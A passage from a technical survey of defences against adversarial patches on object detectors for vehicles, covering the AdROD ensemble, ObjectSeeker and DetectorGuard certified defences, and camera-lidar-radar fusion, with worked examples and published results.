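| Unmodified detector | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Ensemble, weight changes only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Ensemble, shuffling only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Ensemble, both | 0.195 | 0.424 |

The patch could have fooled most members even with a success rate of only 0.195, because under the affirmative rule the attack fails if a single member detects the sign. If ten members each missed the sign 85 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten would miss it only about 20 per cent of the time. A quorum vote could therefore miss many signs that the affirmative rule detects.

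### Ranking weak boxes by disagreement

Under the affirmative rule, the false reports of all ten members accumulate, which contributes to the drop in mAP. A higher confidence threshold would remove many of them, but it would also remove reports of attacked objects, which often have low confidence too.

AdROD separates the two with objectness variance. All members come from the same detector, so their anchors (grid positions) line up without any matching. For each anchor, the fusion step calculates the variance of the members' objectness scores. If a share s of the members give an object a high score h and the rest give it a low score l, the variance is

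s × (1 − s) × (h − l)²

Disagreement is largest when half of the detectors see the object. It is zero when the adversarial patch fools all of them or none, so the method works only when the patch fools some of the detectors but not all.

The fusion rule has four steps:

1. Keep every box with a confidence of at least 0.5, whichever member reported it.
2. Rank the anchors in the frame by objectness variance, and add the less confident boxes at the ten highest-ranked anchors.
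3. Apply NMS to these boxes, which also removes any with a confidence below 0.3.
4. Merge the result with the output of the unmodified detector, which processes the unshuffled image.

In step 4, the rule keeps both boxes if the IoU between an ensemble box and a box from the unmodified detector is below 0.6. If they overlap more than that, there are three cases:

| Labels | More confident | What the rule keeps |
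|---|---|---|
| Same | Either | The unmodified detector's box |
| Different | Ensemble | The ensemble's box |
| Different | Unmodified detector, or a tie | Both boxes |

When the labels match, the rule prefers the unmodified detector's box because shuffling makes the ensemble's boxes less precise.

Step 2 selects anchors by rank, not by a minimum variance, so the ten anchors the detectors disagree on most in every frame get the lower confidence threshold, even when nobody is attacking. The limit of ten could also be a weakness, since several anchors usually cover one object and a scene may contain several attacked objects. AdROD's published image tests have only one attacked object per frame.

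### A stop sign worked by hand

The scores in this example are invented. To keep the example short, we use four members, and step 2 accepts only the highest-ranked anchor. A street scene contains a stop sign with a patch on it, a round red advertisement that the members misclassify as a stop sign, and a car.

| Anchor | Objectness from the four members | Variance | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
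| Stop sign | 0.05, 0.48, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.0385 | 0.43 |
| Advertisement | 0.50, 0.46, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.0005 | 0.47 |
| Car | 0.95, 0.90, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |

The highest confidence for each object is its highest objectness multiplied by its class probability, which is 0.90 for the two apparent signs and 0.95 for the car. No confidence threshold can keep the real sign and remove the advertisement, because the advertisement has the higher confidence. The affirmative rule with a threshold of 0.3 would report two stop signs.

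AdROD's rule keeps the car in step 1. In step 2, it adds the boxes for the real sign, which has by far the highest variance, and leaves out the advertisement. NMS then discards the two boxes with confidences below 0.3 and, of the remaining two, keeps the one with the higher confidence, 0.43.

The final result also depends on the unmodified detector. If it reports the car, the rule uses its box for the car. If the patch makes it miss the sign, the ensemble's stop sign stays in the list because no other box overlaps it. If it labels the sign an umbrella with a confidence of 0.35, the stop sign replaces the umbrella because the ensemble's confidence of 0.43 is higher. If its confidence is 0.60, both labels remain, and the vehicle's software has to handle a stop sign and an umbrella in the same place. The advertisement would also return to the list if the unmodified detector reported it.

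### What the rule gains over accepting every report

On the stop signs attacked with SysAdv, AdROD's fusion rule and the affirmative rule both had an attack success rate of 0.195. On ordinary images, AdROD's rule had an mAP of 0.541, compared with 0.424 for the affirmative rule. The unmodified detector's mAP was 0.562, so AdROD's rule reduced the loss in mAP from 0.138 to 0.021.

The comparison does not show how much of this improvement comes from objectness variance. AdROD's rule also adds the unmodified detector, which runs on unshuffled images and can restore objects that the shuffled members miss. An affirmative ensemble that included the unmodified detector would be a better comparison. The designers also chose the 0.5 confidence threshold using SysAdv on stop signs, so this test somewhat favours their settings. They then used the same settings against other patches and objects.

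These further tests covered ten combinations of patch and object, and AdROD had the lowest or second-lowest success rate in every one. The patches were digital, and the attacker designed them without considering any defence. The table averages the published success rates for each kind of object. The last column gives the running time as a multiple of the unmodified detector's.

| Defence | Stop sign | Person | Traffic light | Car | Time |
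|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 6.7 |
| LGS | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 5.6 |
| Jedi | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.88 | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 96.6 |
| Training on stop-sign patches | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1 |
| AdROD | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 13.1 |

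LGS smooths areas where pixel values change abruptly, while SAC and Jedi locate the patch and remove it. All three work when the patch has the properties they look for. SAC did best on traffic lights but had no effect on the stop-sign attacks. ObjectSeeker, which runs a detector on many masked copies of the image, did poorly with patches that overlapped the object. A detector trained on attacked stop signs slightly outperformed AdROD on stop signs, but it did not protect the detection of people. AdROD's advantage is that it performs consistently across objects and patches it has not been trained on.

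The tests compare AdROD with LGS, SAC and Jedi, but not with NutNet, PAD or NAPGuard, which scored higher in the benchmark from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. In that benchmark, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard raised the average precision for attacked people from 31 to about 76 per cent, while LGS reached 72 per cent, SAC 61 and Jedi 59. It is therefore unclear whether AdROD would beat the best defences available.

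### Starting the ensemble only when an object vanishes

Ten members take about 13 times as long as one detector. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the speed drops from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. Beyond ten members, the running time keeps growing almost in proportion to their number, but the success rate hardly improves.

AdROD therefore has a second mode that normally runs only the unmodified detector and starts the ensemble on demand. It relies on the fact that printed patches seldom work from every distance. A car usually detects a patched sign from far away and loses it on the way in. The on-demand mode works as follows:

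1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting motion from noisy measurements, tracks the position and size of every detected object.
2. If an object vanishes without first shrinking, as it would if it were receding or disappearing behind something, the system puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting where it should be.
3. If the unmodified detector finds the object again within three frames, the system treats the gap as an ordinary miss.
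4. Otherwise, the system generates detectors one at a time and keeps only detections that match a watched object. It stops as soon as it has recovered every watched object.
5. If it recovers nothing for some time, it issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

When nothing is missing, this mode adds 3 per cent to the running time. During an attack, it took 5.08 times as long as one detector on average and processed 13.9 frames per second. That corresponds to between three and four generated detectors per frame, according to the published formula for running time. A frame in which all ten generated detectors fail takes as long as it would in the continuous mode.

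A shorter wait in step 3 makes the attack less successful but starts the ensemble more often. In an outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 3.3 per cent of frames when the system waited for one missed frame, 5.8 per cent when it waited for three and 7.9 per cent when it waited for five. When it waited for only one, the system started the ensemble after almost every ordinary miss.

The on-demand mode cannot help if the patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view, because there is no track to lose. AdROD considers such steady suppression difficult in practice and suggests running the ensemble periodically as a fallback. Newer attacks are designed to achieve it. For example, *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains clothing patterns with a penalty on changes in the detector's score between consecutive frames. A mislabelling attack could also escape notice if the tracker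 treats the relabelled box as the same object.

### Tests on the road and in simulation

The designers attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The unmodified detector recognised the sign until the camera was about 12 metres away. The attack then succeeded in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack's success rate was 2.5 per cent with AdROD's continuous mode and 5.8 per cent with the on-demand mode. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for an earlier version of the system in *Demo Abstract*, where it detected the sign in 98 per cent of frames outdoors and 92 per cent indoors.

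The defence also worked with Faster R-CNN. In the outdoor test, it cut the attack's success rate from 0.635 to 0.090 in continuous mode with only two members, and to 0.071 in on-demand mode with up to four.

Results were weaker with someone else's equipment. The organisers of a vehicle security challenge drove past a patched sign at 20 km/h and recorded it with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign appear smaller. The patch designers, who received the recordings afterwards, had prepared one patch for images 640 pixels wide and another for 1,280.

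| Patch | No defence | Continuous mode | On-demand mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| High resolution | 0.759 | 0.310 | 0.345 |

These figures would fit recordings of only 32 and 29 frames, or about three seconds each at the camera's ten frames per second. If so, the two modes differed by a single frame on the high-resolution patch. Even so, the attack succeeded about ten times as often against the continuous mode as it had on the designers' own road.

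A car can stop in time without detecting the sign in every frame. The designers tested this with a simulated car that brakes after detecting a stop sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. As a rough illustration, suppose the period is ten frames and misses are independent. With the high-resolution patch's success rates, the car would detect the sign in at least three frames 99.8 per cent of the time with the continuous mode and about 44 per cent with no defence.

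In the simulation, the car approached a patched sign at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h and processed 20 frames per second. With the unmodified detector, it failed to stop more often as the speed rose. With either mode of AdROD, it never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still never missed a stop in continuous mode but missed a few in on-demand mode.

AdROD runs slower than 20 frames per second on the Jetson during an attack, so the simulations at lower frame rates are more realistic. The continuous mode had no missed stops at 40 km/h even at 5 frames per second, about the rate it reaches on that computer. The on-demand mode missed more stops at 5 to 10 frames per second, partly because it waits for three missed frames. During that wait, a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres at 20 frames per second but 6.7 metres at 5.

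### Attackers who know the defence

In tests of AdROD, two adaptive attacks tried to hide stop signs. The attacker knew how AdROD works but could not predict the random numbers for a given frame.

In one of them, the attacker designs a patch to fool the unmodified detector and several generated detectors at the same time. What the attacker knows varies from a collection of previously generated weights to the hypernetwork itself, and the ranges in the table cover these levels of knowledge.

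| Detectors used to design the patch | Success against the unmodified detector | Success against AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector only | 0.728 | 0.195 |
| Unmodified and 2 generated | 0.621–0.628 | 0.241–0.257 |
| Unmodified and 10 generated | 0.222–0.326 | 0.153–0.184 |

The worst result for AdROD was therefore 0.257, a moderate increase over the 0.195 for a patch designed without knowledge of the defence.

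The other adaptive attack also targets the variance ranking. It penalizes disagreement between members, so that the attacked sign's objectness varies less and the sign is less likely to be among the ten highest-ranked anchors. The penalty never raised the attack's success rate. Hiding the sign and making different detectors respond alike are goals that interfere with each other.

These results are encouraging, but an attacker with more computing time or a better search method might find a better patch. Patches designed against ten generated detectors did badly even against the unmodified detector, which was among their targets, so the search for a patch was probably failing before AdROD's fusion rule had any effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found a similar pattern among older defences. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but had more trouble with DIFFender,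 whose random image-restoration step makes it harder to optimise a patch.

Both adaptive attacks targeted the continuous mode. The obvious threat to the on-demand mode is a patch that hides the object from the start, and the published tests do not include one.

### Why fabricated objects need something else

AdROD's designers state that it does not address attacks that invent objects. This is because its fusion rule lets one generated member add a false object by reporting it with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The unmodified detector can also add one, because the merge keeps its reports unless the ensemble gives an overlapping box a different label with higher confidence. AdROD's rule therefore has much the same weakness to invented objects as the affirmative rule.

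Disagreement can even make the ensemble more likely to accept a false object. If a pattern makes half of the members detect a sign that isn't there, the objectness variance at that spot is high, so the rule lowers the confidence needed to accept it.

*ODPure*, by contrast, is a backdoor defence that treats unstable detections as likely effects of an attack. It runs one detector on many copies of the image, each corrupted by noise, blur or a similar effect and then repaired by an image-generating network. Real objects tend to appear in most copies, whereas the effect of a backdoor's trigger appears in some and not others. ODPure therefore groups the boxes from all copies and discards those that appear too rarely. When a mislabelling backdoor had reduced a detector's mAP on COCO to 0.4 per cent, ODPure restored it to 52.0 per cent.

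AdROD assumes that an unstable detection is a real object that an attacker is hiding, while ODPure assumes that the detection is false. The variance alone cannot show which assumption is correct, so an operator who expects both kinds of attack needs further evidence, such as a second sensor.

### Raising an alarm without choosing an answer

Disagreement is easier to use if the system only has to detect that an attack is under way. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. The method matches the two networks' objects by label and an IoU of at least 0.5, then calculates a consistency score with the F1 formula, treating the segmentation network's output as the correct answers. A low score raises an alarm, whether the attack hides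 objects, adds fake ones or changes their labels.

They altered 1,000 driving images by up to 16 of 255 levels per pixel and tested 30 pairs of networks. For each pair, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen ordinary one. This chance was above 85 per cent for every pair and 99.9 per cent for the best.

The best pairs of networks had similar designs, whereas an ensemble needs different designs to recover hidden objects. An attack on one network transferred easily to a similar one but caused different errors there, so their outputs disagreed. When the designs differed, the network that wasn't attacked often stayed correct, so the two outputs agreed more and the alarm was slightly less reliable. An adaptive attack that fooled both networks and made their outputs more alike raised the average consistency score from about 0.1 to 0.52,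 compared with 0.91 for ordinary images. The alarm still ranked attacked and ordinary images correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

A patch that hides a single object could be harder to notice, because the score covers the whole image. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects and the attacker hides one from the detector. All nine of the detector's objects still match, as do nine of the segmentation network's ten, so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.95. That is higher than the average score for ordinary images. But in a road test by Chen and colleagues, a printed attack on a stop sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres but not the segmentation network, and the alarm detected it. The vehicle only logged the alarm, so the test did not show how a car should respond to one.

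Checking individual parts of the image for objects the detector missed avoids the problem of averaging over the whole image. DetectorGuard, a 2021 defence described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that none of the detector's boxes account for. For some objects, it can prove that no patch within set limits can hide them without triggering the alert, and it reduces accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1 per cent.

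## Running one detector on masked copies, with a guarantee

To prove that no patch can hide an object, as DetectorGuard does for some objects, a defence has to limit how much of its calculation the patch can affect. One way is to make many copies of the image, mask a different part of each, and run the same detector on all of them. The runs act as the members of an ensemble. If the mask in one copy covers the whole patch, the detector's output on that copy is the same whatever pattern the attacker prints.

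Wherever the patch is placed, at least one mask must therefore cover it completely. *CrossCert* (2024), a defence for image classifiers, relies on this condition and treats the label from each masked copy as a vote. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), the best-known method for object detectors, accepts boxes from single copies instead of counting votes.

### The earlier DetectorGuard

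*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first proof of this kind for patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that outputs a grid of values, each of which depends on a square of the image only 33 pixels wide. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can affect at most 8 by 8 positions in the 48 by 48 grid. The values cannot fall below zero, so the worst an attacker can do is set the affected ones to zero. If the remaining values still form a clear cluster on an object, either one of the detector's boxes overlaps the object or the system raises an alert.

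With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, the guarantee held for 24.6 per cent of PASCAL VOC objects when the patch was far from the object, 18.6 per cent when it was near and 7.5 per cent when it was on the object. The system raised false alerts on 4 per cent of ordinary images. It outputs no detections when it raises an alert, whereas ObjectSeeker always outputs boxes. ObjectSeeker's guarantee can also include the label, which this system's guarantee does not cover.

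### How ObjectSeeker works

With its standard settings, ObjectSeeker processes an image as follows:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts. Make one copy with the first part masked and another with the second part masked, which gives 120 copies in all.
2. Run the detector on the original image and on every copy.
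3. Discard a box from a masked copy if more than 60 per cent of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the original image.
4. Group the remaining boxes from masked copies if they have the same label and at least about 90 per cent of one lies inside another. Replace each group with a single box that covers all of its boxes.
5. Output the boxes from the original image together with the merged boxes.

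Step 3 measures overlap by intersection over area (IoA), the area two boxes share divided by the area of the first box. IoU would not work well here. If a mask covers the back of a motorbike, the detector may draw a box around the front half only. That box has an IoU of about 0.5 with the box for the whole motorbike, but an IoA of 1, so step 3 counts it as a duplicate.

When there is no attack, the detector usually finds a good box for each object in the original image, and step 3 removes the duplicate boxes from the masked copies. When a patch hides an object in the original image, the boxes from the masked copies have no match there, so they reach the final list. The operator does not need to know the patch's size, shape or position in advance.

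The patch may fool the detector on most of the copies. If a line does not cross the patch, exactly one of its two copies is patch-free. A square patch that covers 1 per cent of a square image is a tenth as wide as the image, so it crosses three or four lines in each direction. That leaves 52 to 54 patch-free copies out of 120, and in many of those the mask also hides the object, so a majority vote could fail. ObjectSeeker needs only one good copy, because steps 3 to 5 amount to an affirmative rule with duplicates removed.

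### What the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues certify objects one at a time. An object counts as certified if no attack within the following limits can hide it:

| Condition | Setting in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Attack | One patch that tries to hide the object |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the detector and the defence |
| Patch content | Any pixel values |
| Patch size | A square covering 1 per cent of the image's pixels |
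| Far position | More than 10 per cent of the image's width and height away from the object |
| On-object position | At least one pixel of the patch inside the object's box |
| Near position | Everywhere else |
| Finding the object | The final list has a box with the right label that overlaps the object at all |

The certification program tries every allowed position of the patch and certifies an object only if the object passes at all of them. Certified recall is the share of all marked objects that are certified. The program needs the object's correct box and an image without a patch, so it measures the defence in advance on test images. It cannot certify a pedestrian in front of a car that is running ObjectSeeker.

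### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the detector finds the object in a patch-free copy and draws a box around it. The attacker cannot change that box, but may control every box from the original image and from the copies in which the patch is visible. Those boxes could remove the patch-free copy's box from the final list in only two ways.

In step 3, a box from the original image can remove the good box only if it has the same label and covers more than 60 per cent of it. The box that removes it then overlaps the object itself, and the share of the object that it covers is greater than

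(0.6 × area of the good box − area of the good box outside the object) / area of the object

In step 4, the good box may merge with others, but the merged box still contains it. So if the expression above is greater than zero, the final list always includes a box with the right label on the object. The expression is greater than zero whenever more than 40 per cent of the good box lies on the object.

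### A patch beside a pedestrian

This small example uses an image of 400 by 400 pixels and only three vertical and three horizontal lines, at 100, 200 and 300 pixels from the left and top edges, which give 12 masked copies. A pedestrian occupies the area from 210 to 270 pixels across and 120 to 280 pixels down. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels, 1 per cent of the image, is 20 pixels to the left of the pedestrian, from 150 to 190 pixels across and 180 to 220 pixels down.

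| Line | Part masked in the patch-free copy | Pedestrian in that copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, 100 | Right | Hidden |
| Vertical, 200 | Left | Fully visible |
| Vertical, 300 | Left | Hidden |
| Horizontal, 100 | Bottom | Hidden |
| Horizontal, 200 | None, because the line crosses the patch | – |
| Horizontal, 300 | Top | Hidden |

Five of the 12 copies are free of the patch, and only one of those shows the pedestrian. Suppose the detector draws a slightly too wide box on that copy, from 205 to 275 across and from 120 to 280 down. Its area is 70 × 160 = 11,200 pixels, of which 1,600 lie outside the pedestrian. Even if the attacker hides the pedestrian in the original image and in all seven copies that show the patch, this box still reaches the final list.

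The attacker could instead make the detector draw a misplaced "pedestrian" box on the original image, so that step 3 discards the good box. The misplaced box must cover more than 0.6 × 11,200 = 6,720 pixels of the good box. At most 1,600 of these lie outside the pedestrian, so the misplaced box covers more than 5,120 of the pedestrian's 9,600 pixels, or 53 per cent. A misplaced box with any other label would not affect the good box.

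The guarantee puts no limit on the size of the final box. A "pedestrian" box covering the whole image would remove the good box and still count as finding the pedestrian, even though the car could not use it to locate the pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues also tested a version that certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With the YOLOR detector, this version certified 48.3 per cent of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8 per cent on COCO.

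### Certified and ordinary accuracy

The main tests used YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone. They covered PASCAL VOC, COCO and the driving dataset KITTI. The table gives mAP@0.5 without an attack and certified recall with correct labels, both as percentages.

| Images and detector | mAP, detector alone | mAP, ObjectSeeker | Certified, far patch | Certified, near patch | Certified, patch on object |
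|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC, Mask R-CNN | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Mask R-CNN | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI, Mask R-CNN | 89.5 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

The system lowers ordinary accuracy by at most 1.4 points. For the certified figures, Xiang and colleagues set the confidence thresholds so that, without an attack, the system found 80 per cent of objects on VOC and KITTI and 60 per cent on COCO. The certified figures are best compared with these shares rather than with 100 per cent. One certified figure exceeds 80 per cent because certification requires only some overlap, while the ordinary score requires an IoU of 0.5.

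If the attacker can put the patch anywhere, the figures for a patch on the object apply, because that position is the hardest to defend. In this case, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR can certify fewer than one in five objects on VOC. DetectorGuard, which ignores labels, certified 12.0 per cent with the same detector, compared with 21.5 per cent for a version of ObjectSeeker that also ignores them.

Certified recall is a lower limit, so a defended detector will still find some uncertified objects under a real attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested both certified defences against T-SEA, an attack that hides people. With one patch and YOLOv3 as the detector, the average precision for people was 32.2 per cent without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87.4. However, T-SEA was not designed to beat any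 of these defences. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's score without limit, but it could not hide an object certified by DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker.

The 121 detector runs make ObjectSeeker slow, as the AdROD comparison showed. But the runs are independent, so several graphics cards can share them. With eight cards, ten lines in each direction and smaller images, Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 40 milliseconds per image.

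### When the patch covers the object

A mask that covers a patch on the object also covers part of the object. Suppose the patch in the example moves onto the pedestrian's torso, from 220 to 260 pixels across and from 180 to 220 down. With three lines in each direction, every patch-free copy hides the pedestrian completely. With 30 lines, 13 pixels apart, the best patch-free copies show either the top 49 or the bottom 59 of the pedestrian's 160 rows of pixels, so the detector has to recognise a pedestrian from the head and shoulders or from the legs.

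Even if the detector draws a perfect box around the legs, the guarantee is weak. That box covers about 37 per cent of the pedestrian, and step 3 may replace it with one that covers only 60 per cent of that area, or 22 per cent of the pedestrian. A small object may be completely hidden. In the test images, 9.7 per cent of VOC objects and 47.2 per cent of COCO objects were smaller than the patch.

The same weakness appears when a box must cover a larger share of an object to count as finding it. By the formula above, ObjectSeeker cannot guarantee that a box covers more than 60 per cent of an object. If every certified object reached that limit, certified recall averaged over required coverage from 0 to 100 per cent would be 0.6 times the certified recall when any overlap counts.

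| YOLOR on VOC | Certified, any overlap | Highest possible average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far patch | 58.9 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Near patch | 46.7 | 28.0 | 25.7 |
| Patch on object | 18.0 | 10.8 | 4.4 |

Nearly all certified objects stay certified up to the limit when the patch is far away, but when the patch is on the object, the guarantee often covers only a small piece of the object.

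Patch size also matters mainly for patches on the object, where certified recall fell steadily as the patch grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the image. Recall hardly changed for far and near patches. The patch's shape made little difference. For a patch on the object, certified recall stayed between 16.8 and 21.3 per cent as the shape ranged from a square to a strip 16 times as long as it was wide.

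Defending against two patches requires masks that cover both. Xiang and colleagues combined 40 masks in pairs and tested 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5 per cent of the image. They report certified recall of 51.7 per cent for patches far from the object, 24.6 per cent for patches near it and 5.1 per cent for patches on it. They checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates and do not prove that the objects are safe from every pair.

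### Certified fusion in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates are mostly for image classifiers. *CEAR* (2026) certifies an ensemble of different networks by running each one on many copies of an image with random noise added. If the probability of the ensemble's most likely label is reliably above one half, it gives a guarantee against small changes spread over the whole image. Otherwise it gives no answer.

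A simple certified alarm checks whether every masked copy gets the same label as the original image, so it cannot certify an image if any copy gets a different label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some of these images. *MRCert* (2026) is intended to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch. This would address a car's inability to determine which objects are certified, but the method labels whole images rather than individual objects.

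Bounding boxes are harder to certify because a proof must also cover their positions, their number and the removal of duplicates. *LipSSD* (2026) reviews two formal methods from 2025. One handles detectors that find a single object, and the other certifies a runway detector on images of 128 by 128 pixels. Neither method works for large detectors yet.

The older *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) runs one detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of each coordinate only slightly, which limits how far the median can move. If the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, is half the standard deviation of the noise, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the coordinate's distribution without an attack. By this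 measure, a bold patch far exceeds any practical limit. The method also needs about 2,000 detector runs per image.

There still seems to be no certificate for merging the boxes of several different detectors. ObjectSeeker could supply one, because its proof works for any detector whose output depends only on the image it receives. An operator could treat a whole ensemble, including its fusion rule, as a single detector and run it on the original image and all 120 masked copies. With six detectors, this would take 726 detector runs per image. The guarantee would then hold even if the patch fooled every member wherever it was visible. It would not hold against an intruder who rewrites the members' outputs, since masking the image does not prevent that.

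### Wrong labels and invented objects

In a mislabelling attack, ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers keeping the correct label but not removing the wrong one. Suppose a patch beside a stop sign makes the detector label it an umbrella in the original image, but the detector still labels it a stop sign in a copy where the patch is masked. Boxes with different labels never remove each other, so both reach the final list.

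Neither ObjectSeeker nor DetectorGuard limits the number of false boxes an attacker can add. In ObjectSeeker, any masked copy that still shows the patch can add one. Xiang and Mittal suggest passing each box to a separate classifier that resists patches, and dropping the box if the classifier labels it as background. They present this as a practical measure without a proof, and it may fail if the patch fills most of the false box.

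*PatchDEMUX* (2025) does limit false reports, but for classifiers that list every kind of object in an image. It calculates the smallest number of correct labels and the largest number of false labels that any allowed patch could leave. If an image contains four kinds of object, and a patch can remove at most one correct label and add at most two false ones, certified recall is 3/4 and certified precision is 3/5. Because the output has no boxes, an invented pedestrian would not count as an error if a real pedestrian were elsewhere in the image.

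A similar limit for boxes would conflict with the way ObjectSeeker protects hidden objects. A rule could drop any box that the detector doesn't also find in every masked copy where that part of the image is visible. This would remove an invented object some distance from the patch, because the detector would not find it in copies where the mask covers the patch. But the attacker could also remove a real object by hiding it from the detector in a single copy, and the unanimous rule has the same weakness.

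## Combining detectors on different sensors or in different vehicles

A printed patch can fool every detector that uses the same camera image, but detectors that use different sensors are harder to fool at the same time. Lidar, for example, measures distances with laser pulses, so a flat printed pattern that fools a camera-based detector may not affect one that uses lidar. Combining detectors in two vehicles also gives some protection, because they sense the scene from different angles.

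Detectors that have not been fooled disagree more often when they use different sensors or see the scene from different positions. Cameras need light, and lidar returns only a few points from a small or distant object. Lidar also shows the shape of a stop sign but little of what is printed on it, so it can help confirm that something is there but cannot correct a camera detector that labels the sign an umbrella.

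Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar detector independently find a pedestrian with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the fusion rule keeps an object only if at least two detectors report it. Without an attack, the rule keeps the pedestrian 88 per cent of the time. If an attacker hides the pedestrian from the camera, the lidar and radar detectors must both report the pedestrian, which happens 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6).

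### Camera and lidar in one network

Systems that use several sensors often combine them inside one network instead of voting on finished boxes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, compared two such designs, both based on the YOLOv4 detector:

- **Early fusion** converts the lidar points into two image-like maps and stacks them on the red, green and blue channels, so the network receives a five-channel image.
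- **Late fusion** extracts features from the camera image and the lidar maps separately, then joins the features and passes them to a shared final stage that draws the boxes.

Neither design produces separate lists of detections that could outvote each other. (In research on vehicles that share data, "late fusion" usually means merging finished boxes.)

The models learned to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the Waymo driving dataset. On 202 unattacked test images, early fusion had an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. Each attack targeted one sensor, changing pixels or shifting lidar points either everywhere or only inside the boxes around cars. Fusion was generally more robust than a network with only the attacked sensor. Early fusion was clearly more robust than late fusion when the attacker could change the whole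 image, but the two were almost equal under the other attacks.

Wang and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images, as these mAP figures show:

| Attacked examples used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.350 |
| Lidar points on cars | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| All lidar points | 0.301 | 0.295 |
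| Whole camera image | 0.200 | – |

Training an early-fusion model on attacked images made it less robust to most image attacks, and training on attacks against one sensor usually weakened the model against attacks on the other. One model learned to draw such a large box around a car that the box was of little use for steering past it. Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly. After adversarial training, early and late fusion performed about equally.

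### Attacks that reach more than one sensor

Later work gives less reason to rely on a second sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked five methods that combine a camera with radar. Moderate changes to the camera input severely reduced accuracy in object detection and depth estimation. The radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on object detection, possibly because the networks rely mainly on the camera. If so, an intact radar signal could do little to correct errors caused by altered camera input.

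An attacker can also change the object itself. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a single, physically plausible three-dimensional object that degrades both camera-only detectors and detectors that combine camera and lidar. Unlike a flat print, an object with a designed shape can affect the lidar measurements as well as the camera image.

An attacker can make false lidar data agree with the image from an unattacked camera. Hallyburton's dissertation, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025), presents the frustum attack, named after the pyramid-shaped region of space behind each box in an image. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so everything in that region appears inside the same box. A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres appears as wide as an object 0.6 metres wide at 10 metres. A cluster of false lidar points less than 0.6 metres wide at 10 metres can therefore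 fall inside the real car's box. A rule that checks only whether the two sensors agree in the image would find no conflict, but the vehicle may brake for a false obstacle 20 metres closer than the car.

### What vehicles share

Vehicles can share what they detect, so one vehicle's system can include objects hidden from it behind a building or a lorry. They send either raw sensor readings, feature maps from inside the detector's neural network, or finished bounding boxes. Each vehicle then acts as a member of the ensemble, and an attacker who controls one can send false data to the others.

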